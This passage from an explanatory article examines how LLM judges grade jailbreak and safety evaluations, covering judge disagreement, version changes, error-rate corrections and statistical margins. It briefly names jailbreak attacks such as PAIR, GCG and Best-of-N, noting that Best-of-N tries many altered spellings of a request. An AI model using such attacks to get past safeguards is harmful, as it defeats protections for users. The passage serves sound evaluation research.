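With the same prompts, Sonnet was about 3 points stricter than either of the others. GLM-5's high score came from its prompts.

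Zhang also measured how well rankings of the six models agreed, using Kendall's τ. This statistic is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ was 0.89 when only Sonnet's prompt changed and 0.74 when the judge could change too.

#### Judges that nearly agree

Replacing the judge model sometimes makes little difference. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded responses with the same rubric and agreed on 92% to 95% of them. GPT-4o mini rated 98% to 100% of responses harmless and Sonnet rated 93% to 96% harmless, so the training method under test looked effective with either judge.

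As with Command-A's safety verdicts, high agreement between the judges is not very informative here, because nearly all responses fell under one label. On one attack, GPT-4o mini labeled 2% of responses harmful and Sonnet labeled 7%, so switching from GPT-4o mini to Sonnet would more than triple the measured failure rate.

In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), five judges with the same prompt rated 330 responses for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average ratings ranged from 3.17 to 3.58. The averages for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini differed by only 0.01, but judges from the same company are not always this close.

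### A new release of the same judge

A newer judge may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for safety tests, compared two candidate judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on the same 190 conversation turns with the same prompt at temperature zero. GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of the turns as compliance and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7%. They disagreed about this label on 14 turns, and in all 14 it was GPT-4o that labeled the response as compliance. Random differences would almost certainly have gone in both directions.

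A tester who switched judges from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 between two reports could therefore announce a fall of more than 7 points for a target model that had not changed. *MUSE* uses GPT-5.2 as its judge, partly because GPT-4o was already the attacker and one of the target models.

Even adjacent releases of a judge model can rank models differently. Ayyagari compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as judges of ten models on the general benchmark Arena-Hard. Kendall's τ between their rankings was 0.78, which means they ordered about 5 of the 45 model pairs differently. Between two single runs of the same judge, τ averaged 0.90 for version 4.5 and 0.92 for version 4.6, or about two reversed pairs. The comparison between versions used averages over ten runs, so grading noise probably explains only a small part of their disagreement.

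On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, the average score for the same answers also fell, from 8.33 with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge to 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6. A chart that combined the two would show a drop of 0.69 points at the upgrade.

Across all the judges, the agreement on Arena-Hard did not follow company lines:

| Pair of judges | Kendall's τ | Model pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | about 3 of 45 |
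| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | about 5 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | about 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | about 8 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | about 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | about 13 |

The lowest figure, 0.42, is not statistically distinguishable from no correlation because only ten models were ranked. On Arena-Hard, a limit of 2,048 tokens also cut off about 13% of the candidate models' answers. One judge may penalize an unfinished answer more than another, which would change the agreement between them. On AlpacaEval 2, where the limit had little effect, the τ values Ayyagari could calculate were higher, between 0.87 and 0.96, but these excluded Sonnet 4.6.

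Ayyagari also checked 15 orderings expected from the models' size, generation or public reputation. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that graded them. In one case, Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. It may have favored its own answers, or the judges may have treated the unfinished answers differently.

These general benchmarks, like Yorke's substitutions of one judge for another, show that a stable result from one judge may not hold with a different judge. They don't measure how far a safety ranking would move.

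### Moving names and retired judges

If a tester calls the judge by an alias and the provider moves the alias to a new release, the next score reflects changes in both the target model and the judge. If the score falls from 12% to 5%, the tester can't tell from the percentages alone whether the target model became safer.

A tester who saves the old responses can grade them again with the new judge and compare old and new responses on the same scale. This separates the effect of the new judge from changes in the responses. Recording the judge version that the service reports also helps. Ayyagari called the judges by alias but checked that the reported version stayed constant for each one throughout the main experiment.

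A retired version causes a more visible problem, because the script stops working. OpenAI classifies its models as active, deprecated or shut down. It announces retirements by email and in its documentation, and customers can keep using a deprecated model until its shutdown date. After that, the standard API rejects requests for it.

The notice given before a judge model is retired can be short compared with how long a published safety score stays in use. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Deprecations* announced the retirement of a group of older GPT versions over the following six to twelve months. A company email, posted on its developer forum as *Deprecation notice*, gave three to six months for another group, which included versions with dates in their names, with the first shutdowns in July 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI also added two aliases ending in "chat-latest" to its deprecation list.

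A safety study can lose its judge model when the provider retires it. According to the vendor Private DevOps, OpenAI is retiring gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. *Depth, Not Breadth* names its judge only as gpt-5-mini. If it used that version, nobody will be able to repeat its grading through OpenAI's standard API after the shutdown, even with all the stored responses.

A verifier could still recompute the published percentage from the saved verdicts, which would catch an arithmetic mistake. Grading the responses again would require a different judge. If the new score didn't match, the verifier couldn't tell whether the original grading was faulty or the two judges grade differently.

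Benchmarks also replace their judges on purpose. Messing notes that AILuminate combined the verdicts of several judges in version 1.0 but has used a single evaluator, trained by MLCommons, since version 1.2. Messing describes the new evaluator as deterministic, so its verdicts should repeat exactly, but that doesn't make them comparable with the old ones. If a model scored better on version 1.2 than its predecessor did on version 1.0, the model may be safer or the new evaluator may be more lenient. Only grading both models' responses with the same evaluator would show which.

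## Comparing judges with human labels

Even a perfectly repeatable judge can produce a false difference between two models if it makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's. To measure those mistakes, people have to read the responses and label them independently.

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful. Its *specificity* is the share of truly harmless responses that it labels harmless. If θ is the true harmful rate, *q*<sub>1</sub> the sensitivity and *q*<sub>0</sub> the specificity, the expected raw score *p* is

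$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the harm the judge catches, and the second is its false positives. Suppose models A and B each write 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. The judge's sensitivity is 90% on both models, but its specificity is 90% on model A and 98% on model B, perhaps because model A discusses the harmful topic at length while refusing.

| | Model A | Model B |
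|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 90 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Attack success rate | 18.0% | 10.8% |

Model B looks 7.2 points safer even though the two models are equally safe. The usual margin of error for this difference is only about 3 points, so most readers would think the gap is real.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still give them different scores when their true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. The systems score 60% and 46%, because the judge mostly makes false positives on one and mostly misses harm on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for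 harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. Similarly, in the human evaluation for *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, a GPT judge agreed especially poorly with people on responses from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models.

### Human labels on jailbreak outputs

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) concluded that judges of jailbreak attacks do little better than a coin toss. They sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B. They used plain requests and four attacks: PAIR, GCG, a version of GCG that learns from a judge's feedback, and Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered spellings of a request. People rated the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 or more as harmful. The team then compared these labels with the verdicts of Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's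 classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

Some of the paper's figures seem to be wrong. The team labeled 2,370 responses and hired labelers for another 4,272, which makes 6,642, the total in the abstract. The figure of 6,442 elsewhere in the paper looks like a typo. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful labels (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls from rating 1 to rating 5. With that pattern, ratings 3 to 5 can cover at most 60% of the responses, so 78% can't be harmful.

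For the main test, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for each combination of model and attack. The results varied in three ways:

- **By target model.** On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27B version of Gemma. Smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge on average.
- **By attack.** The team measured how often JailJudge gave a harmful response a higher score than a harmless one, where 50% is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, this ranged from 48% with the judge-guided version of GCG to 64% with ordinary GCG. A different cutoff would therefore not have helped much.
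- **By topic.** Accuracy differed between categories of harm and between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 easiest requests raised the average accuracy to 70%, from either 57% or 53%, since the paper gives both figures.

Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

#### What "near chance" describes

People labeled only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT's fine-tuned scorer, had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Suppose a judge correctly labels all 900 plain refusals in a test of 1,000 responses, and 55 of the other 100. Its accuracy is 55% on the harder responses but 95.5% overall. "Near chance" therefore does not fairly describe how judges do on all responses.

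The hard cases still matter because the attack success rate depends almost entirely on them. In this example, the 900 refusals add no successes, so all of the judge's errors are in the responses that determine the score. Of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, people rated only about 22% as harmful. This share, the judge's *precision*, depends on the mix of attacks and would be different in another test.

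Some of the disagreement also comes from different definitions of harm. The labelers looked for intent and compliance, so they could count malware that doesn't run, or a partial answer full of warnings, as harmful. HarmBench's classifier uses a stricter definition and might reasonably count neither as harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues then multiplied each attack success rate by the judge's precision. In one case, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least. This correction removes false positives but can't account for harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labeled the responses it had judged harmless.

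### Better results on other responses

HarmBench's classifier did much better in a test by Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, on 596 responses that no judge had filtered. Three people had labeled each one, and the classifier agreed with the majority 90% of the time. Gao also prompted three small general models to grade the same responses. The published precision and sensitivity figures imply these scores:

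| Who graded the 596 responses | Attack success rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 45% | – | – |
| HarmBench's classifier | 53% | 97% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 65% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 17% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 6% | 99% |

The classifier had an advantage because its creators built this set to validate it. In an older test for *JailbreakBench* (2024), it wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless responses, many of them answers to innocent requests that resembled harmful ones. The three general models are small and dated, and a better prompt might have helped them. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, multiplying by precision would also make the score less accurate, lowering it from 8.4% to 7.9% when the true rate is 45%.

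In September 2026, Mu compared six jailbreak evaluators on two sets of human labels. JailbreakQR has 400 responses from four models, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals. Five of the evaluators used the same 27-billion-parameter model as judge, so differences among those five come mainly from their methods.

The most structured methods came closest to the human labels. JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores the response on each, was 92.3% accurate on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongREJECT's rubric reached 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench's classifier reached 88.3% on the first set. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, reached 85.5% on the second set. That is not far above the 78% a judge would get by calling every attack a failure, because people labeled only 73 of those 330 responses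 successful.

JADES leads StrongREJECT by about 11 responses in the first set and 7 in the second. The JADES team also created the first set, so its labels may reflect the team's idea of a successful jailbreak. The evidence that structured grading helps is stronger than the evidence that any particular judge is best.

These results make it harder to attribute Schwinn and colleagues' low accuracies to the missing refusals alone. JailMeter-Eva also has no refusals and the same 22% share of harmful responses, yet the better judges were right more than 90% of the time. StrongREJECT's accuracy figures on JailMeter-Eva imply a precision of about 81%, far above 22%, although Mu used the rubric version instead of the fine-tuned scorer. The filtering by another judge probably explains part of the difference. Schwinn and colleagues also used smaller target models and attacks that can garble the output.

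Judges can also report too little harm. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, collected human labels for samples from two sets of 900 jailbreak responses. After weighting, the human labels gave compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same items. The effective sample sizes were only about 59 and 33, so the human figures have margins of error of roughly 11 and 15 percentage points. Even so, these results make it unlikely that judges always exaggerate attack success.

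### False positives over many tries

A small false positive rate can account for most of a score that counts a request as a success if any of many responses succeeds. Suppose that a model never writes anything harmful and that the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. With one response per request, the attack success rate is 1%. With 100 independent tries, the judge flags at least one response 63% of the time, so the model scores the same as one that complies 1% of the time and is graded by a perfect judge. In Schwinn and colleagues' study, Best-of-N made up to 10,000 tries per request, and with that many tries, a false positive rate of only 0.01% would produce a score of 63%.

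False positives accumulate this quickly only if they are independent across tries. If the judge always flags the harmless responses to 1% of requests and never flags the others, the score stays at 1% regardless of the number of tries. Most real judges probably fall between these two cases.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. In the example with 100 tries, requiring two flagged responses lowers the false score from 63% to 26%, and requiring three lowers it to 8%. The stricter rule also hides real but rare failures, so checking the flagged responses by hand is better when there are few enough to read.

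Some evidence suggests that false positives don't explain most of the gains from repeated sampling. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) corrected its scores for the judge's precision. Some scores fell considerably, but repeated sampling remained much more effective than sampling a single response. Repeated sampling was often less affected by false positives because most successful runs had several flagged responses, and only one had to be truly harmful.

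The number of flagged responses also matters for Schwinn and colleagues' correction. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful, a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success. With five independent flagged responses, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 70%. Multiplying the measured success rate by the precision for a single response is therefore right for an attack that stops at the first flag, but it underestimates the success rate of an attack that collects several.

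### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If the tester knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, the true rate follows from the raw score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted this correction from medical screening, where it dates from 1978. The first step is to collect the terms with θ in the equation for the expected score:

$$p=(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0)$$

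Subtracting 1 − *q*<sub>0</sub> and dividing gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For model A in the first example, the corrected rate is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. For model B, it is 0.088 / 0.88, also 10%, so the correction removes the false gap of 7.2 points.

In practice, the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labeled, called the *calibration set*. With *n* responses in the test and *m*<sub>1</sub> harmful and *m*<sub>0</sub> harmless responses in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

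$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The three terms in the numerator are the uncertainty from the size of the test, from the specificity and from the sensitivity. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples.

Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses from each model in the example, and the judge grades 1,000. The corrected score is 10% ± 7.3 points for model A and 10% ± 3.6 points for model B, so the gap is 0 ± 8.1 points. The correction removes the false difference, but the tester still can't rule out a real difference of 7 points. Because most responses are harmless, most of model A's uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity. Labeling 164 harmless and 36 harmful responses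 instead, close to the split Lee and colleagues recommend, would narrow model A's margin from 7.3 to 6.1 points.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but it is a special case. The judge has a specificity of 70%, so it would give a raw score of 30% if nothing were harmful. The raw score in the example is also 30%, so the estimate is zero and the negative half of the interval is cut off. If the raw score were 50%, the same 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

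### When the correction fails

#### Error rates that differ by model

To save money, a tester might estimate the judge's error rates once and use them for every model. In the example, using the average specificity of 94% for both models would give corrected scores of 14.3% and 5.7%. The gap would grow from 7.2 to 8.6 points because the formula keeps the false difference and divides it by a number below 1.

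Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, still in the wrong direction, with intervals that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false certainty, but the intervals were at least about 100 points wide.

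Human labels don't always reverse a comparison. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use images, one person labeled 250 responses from four experimental conditions. Replacing the judge's verdicts with these labels would change the success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points without reversing any of the main orderings. However, the gap between the two most affected conditions would change by 10.6 points, so a gap smaller than that could have reversed.

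#### Too few labels

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested whether pressure from a user makes models invent facts about things that don't exist. The reference labels came from another language model rather than people, but the statistical problem is the same. The automatic scorer looked accurate overall, yet its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) to 33.3% (7 of 21) across six prompts. With so few responses, the true range could be much smaller.

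In one comparison, a prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels. Crayton tried the correction on another comparison, with 48 labels for each prompt. The estimate was 3.2 points, but the interval of −14.6 to +19.7 was too wide to be useful.

#### Judges near chance

The denominator of the correction, *q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1, is zero for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the sensitivity is 55% and the specificity 50%, the denominator is 0.05, and a one-point error in the raw score becomes a 20-point error in the corrected score.

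The formula fails when a judge never reports harm. In Bin Safi's study, Llama 3.1 8B labeled none of the 900 responses in one set as compliant, although human labelers put the rate at about 28%. The judge's sensitivity was zero and its specificity was 100%, so the formula gives 0 / 0. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-facing agents, similarly concludes that if a judge that misses most failures reports a rate of 0%, nobody can put a limit on the true rate without human labels.

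#### People who disagree

The formula treats human labels as the truth, but people often disagree about borderline responses. Bin Safi had two people label 40 responses from one set and 38 from the other, and they agreed on 85% of the first group and 79% of the second. Human labels also matched Gemini's on less than half of the responses that Gemini had labeled evasive. Lee and colleagues assume that the labelers have a way to settle disagreements among themselves. If a different group of labelers would settle them differently, the "true" rate would change, and the interval doesn't include this uncertainty.

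### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, corrects the score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the responses, and the tester subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its overall score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write this, for a sample of *m* responses, as

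$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac{(\hat Y_1-Y_1)+(\hat Y_2-Y_2)+\dots+(\hat Y_m-Y_m)}{m}$$

where *p̂* is the raw score on the other responses, *Ŷ<sub>j</sub>* is the judge's label for response *j* in the sample, *Y<sub>j</sub>* is the human label, and both labels are 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". Suppose that the judge gives model A a score of 18%. In a random sample of 200 responses, it flags 36, but people call only 20 harmful. The judge's score on the sample is 8 points too high, so the corrected score is 10%.

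Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased when the sample is random, and that with large samples it varies less than the sensitivity and specificity correction. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its labels are only weakly related to the human ones. The table applies their variance formulas to the two models in the example, with 200 random human labels per model and an unlimited number of responses graded by the judge.

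| Method | Standard deviation, model A | Standard deviation, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| PPI++ | 1.7 | 1.1 |

For model A, where the judge is less accurate, the two simpler corrections are both worse than ignoring the judge and reporting the share of the 200 responses that people call harmful. Lee and colleagues found that this can happen with real judges too. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for their correction to beat human labels alone.

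Prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for each model, on a sample of responses that resembles the rest of the test. Suppose the tester instead reuses old labels in which half of the responses are harmful. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% also flags half of them, because its false positives and false negatives cancel out. The judge's average error on these responses is zero, so prediction-powered inference leaves model A's score at 18%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 10%, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on the old responses as on model A's.

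In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method that put the right model ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points with one judge and 13.7 with the other, when the true lead was 4.8 points.

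## How much of a reported difference grading noise can explain

Suppose a developer reports that extra safety training cut harmful responses from 18% to 12% on 200 prompts. A judge graded each response once, so the claim rests on 36 "harmful" verdicts before the training and 24 after. Whether grading noise could produce this drop depends on the judge's flip rate and the number of prompts.

### From a flip rate to a margin of error

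If the judge labels response *i* harmful with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, a single verdict (1 for "harmful", 0 for "safe") has a variance of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). The flip rate of that response is 2*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), exactly twice the variance. Averaging *R* independent verdicts divides the variance by *R*. For a score based on *n* responses with a mean flip rate of *f*, grading alone therefore gives a variance of

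$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{R}=\frac{f}{2nR}$$

The developer has two scores with one verdict per response, so each has a variance of *f*/(2*n*). The variances of independent scores add up, and the difference between the two has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}+\frac{f}{2n}}=\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

With a flip rate of 5% and 200 prompts, the standard deviation of the difference due to grading noise is 1.6 percentage points. If the intervention didn't change the judge's long-run average, 95% of measured differences would fall within ±3.1 points. Grading noise would produce a gap of 6 points or more only about once in 7,000 comparisons, so it can't explain the 6-point drop. With a flip rate of 20%, the range widens to ±6.2 points, and noise would produce a gap that large in about 6% of comparisons, so it could explain the whole drop.

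The table gives the same 95% range for other flip rates and test sizes, in percentage points.

| Flip rate | 200 prompts | 500 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ±1.4 | ±0.9 | ±0.6 |
| 5% | ±3.1 | ±2.0 | ±1.4 |
| 10% | ±4.4 | ±2.8 | ±2.0 |
| 20% | ±6.2 | ±3.9 | ±2.8 |
| 50% (a coin toss on every response) | ±9.8 | ±6.2 | ±4.4 |

The minimum flip rate that would explain a difference *d* is *nd*²/1.96², which is 18.7% for the 6-point drop. Because *d* is squared, a drop half as large, from 18% to 15%, needs only a quarter of that rate, or 4.7%. The flip rates that Ayyagari measured on comparison benchmarks were all below 10%, so rates like those could explain the smaller drop but not the larger one.

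The formula fits the available data reasonably well. Yorke's default judge changed 21.2% of outcomes between runs on 500 prompts. Two runs should typically differ by about 2.1 points if every change were between a win and a loss, and by half as much if every change were to or from a tie. The three actual scores differed from each other by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

When a judge returns a number instead of a label, the average variance of the score on one response replaces *f*/2. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 items ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of an item's score averaged 0.043 to 0.054, depending on which quality the judge rated. Over 200 items, this predicts a 95% range about 0.012 to 0.015 wide for the average score of one run. The team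 reports intervals 0.009 to 0.021 wide, roughly the size of the gaps between neighboring models, and recommends reading its ranking as broad tiers.

### The ordinary error bar already includes grading noise

Most published error bars don't use a flip rate. They treat the verdicts as a random sample from a much larger pool, so the variance depends only on the score and the number of prompts. If the two sets of prompts were independent samples, the standard deviation of the difference would be

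$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18\times 0.82}{200}+\frac{0.12\times 0.88}{200}}\approx 3.6\text{ points}$$

This gives a 95% range of ±7.0 points, so the 6-point drop is not statistically significant at the 95% level, even if the judge never changes a verdict.

It is tempting to add grading noise to the ±7.0, since the calculation never mentions the judge. However, the ±7.0 already contains it. For an average score *p̄*, the variance of a single verdict splits into two parts:

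$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The first part is *f*/2, the grading noise. The second is the variation between responses, since the judge is much more likely to flag some than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* uses the same rule to split total noise into prediction noise and data noise. When a judge grades the responses, grading noise counts as prediction noise because it makes the result vary on a fixed question.

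For the 12% score, the left side is 0.106 at any flip rate. At a flip rate of 5%, grading contributes 0.025 and differences between responses contribute 0.081. A higher flip rate would increase grading's share of the same total. Adding grading noise again would widen the range from ±7.0 to ±7.6 points at a flip rate of 5%, and to ±9.3 at 20%.

The equation also limits how noisy a judge can be. Neither part can be negative, so the flip rate can't exceed 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*), which is 21% for a score of 12%. A judge with a flip rate of 20% is almost at this limit, so it would have to flag nearly every response with a probability near 12%, regardless of what the response contains. Someone who defends a score by arguing that grading noise could explain the whole drop is also admitting that the judge can hardly tell one response from another.

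At a more realistic flip rate of *f* = 5%, removing all the grading noise would narrow the range only from ±7.0 to ±6.2 points, because most of the range comes from the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses.

### Why a re-run should land closer

The ordinary error bar describes how much the score would change if the developer tested the model on another 200 prompts of the same kind. A re-run uses the same prompts, so differences in how risky the prompts are can't change the score.

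Suppose another tester re-grades the saved responses behind the 12% score and gets 17%. With a flip rate of 5%, two gradings of the same responses should differ by no more than 3.1 points in 95% of cases. Independent noise would produce a gap of at least 5 points less than 0.2% of the time, so a change in the judge version, the rubric or the parser is much more likely. A 5-point gap would be within the normal range if the scores came from separate sets of 200 prompts, which would differ by up to 6.4 points in 95% of cases.

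If the tester also samples new responses, *f* must include response noise as well as grading noise. In *The Instability of Safety*, two runs at temperature 1.0 disagreed on about 10% of requests. On 200 prompts, that rate would allow a difference of ±4.4 points, still narrower than the ordinary range.

Using the spread between re-runs as the only error bar is a mistake, because it leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the example of two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and never change their answers. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. Re-runs would show no variation, but the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about five across different sets of questions, so a lead of two doesn't show that the second model is reliably better.

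Several well-known evaluations report error bars that cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks. Messing points out that OpenAI's system cards resample only those attempts, and quotes OpenAI's warning that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing also reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The published intervals, based on re-runs of the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models, but no pair was separated when the intervals also covered the choice of tasks and agent software.

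A few total scores give a poor estimate of the noise. A tester who runs a benchmark five times could calculate the variance of the five total scores, or calculate the variance on each question and average the results. Both methods estimate the same quantity, but the first discards almost all the information in the individual answers. In a simulation with 100 questions, each answered correctly half the time, the variance of the first estimate was about 500 times that of the second.

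### Comparing verdicts on the same prompts

The developer in the example used the same 200 prompts before and after the intervention. Treating them as independent samples ignores this, and it usually makes the error bar too wide. A paired comparison looks at how the verdict on each prompt changed. If *b* prompts go from "harmful" to "safe" and *c* go the other way, the standard deviation of the difference is approximately

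$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

A drop from 36 to 24 means only that *b* is 12 larger than *c*. The margin depends on how many verdicts changed in total:

| From harmful to safe | From safe to harmful | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | ±3.3 points |
| 22 | 10 | ±5.5 points |
| 32 | 20 | ±7.0 points |

The last row is close to what would happen if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. The 6-point drop is statistically significant if no more than 38 verdicts changed, but the two percentages don't show how many did. A developer who also publishes the verdict on each prompt may therefore be able to show that the drop is significant.

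Pairing also removes some of the judge's mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) distinguishes errors that repeat on the same item across conditions from errors that vary each time the judge scores it. If the judge wrongly flags the responses to the same ten prompts before and after the intervention, both scores are 5 points too high, but the difference between them is correct. Errors that vary remain in the difference, and so does any tendency to judge one model more strictly. In the paper's tests of comparisons between judges on real data, false positives rose sharply unless the scores were corrected with human labels.

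#### How much pairing and averaging help

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* studied paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Its example of a typical gain uses HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, and a model that gets half of them right:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
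| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work well together because they reduce different kinds of noise. Pairing cancels differences in difficulty that both models share, and averaging reduces the randomness in each answer.

On most benchmarks in the study, the standard error of a paired difference with one answer per question was about the same as that of a single model's score. If the same held for the 18% and 12% scores, the range would be about ±4.5 to ±5.3 points instead of ±7.0, and the drop would be significant. But all the data came from tests with right and wrong answers, and nobody has shown that verdicts on harmful requests follow the same pattern.

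Once a tester uses pairing, sampling new answers often adds more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from sampling. For checkpoints of a single coding model, it was about a sixth as large. The balance depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a programming test, the choice of questions dominated at temperature 0.2 and sampling dominated at 0.8, but the total noise was similar at both temperatures.

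Averaging can also make trivial differences statistically significant. With enough answers per question, a tester can be sure that a model scoring 61% on accuracy is more accurate than one scoring 60%, even if the difference is too small to matter.

### Prompts and runs in a real ranking

Ayyagari measured how much the choice of prompts and the judge's noise each contribute to the uncertainty of a ranking. The method was a *bootstrap*, which simulates new tests by drawing prompts at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed. For each prompt, it then picked one of the judge's ten verdicts at random. The test was paired, meaning both models in a comparison got the same prompts. Ayyagari called two neighbors in the ranking unresolved if the higher-ranked one came out ahead in less than 95% of 20,000 repetitions.

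To separate the two sources, Ayyagari repeated the procedure with the judge's verdicts averaged, so that only the prompts varied, and with the prompts fixed, so that only the verdicts varied. The table shows how many of the nine neighboring pairs were unresolved.

| Benchmark and judge | Prompts only | Runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
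| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
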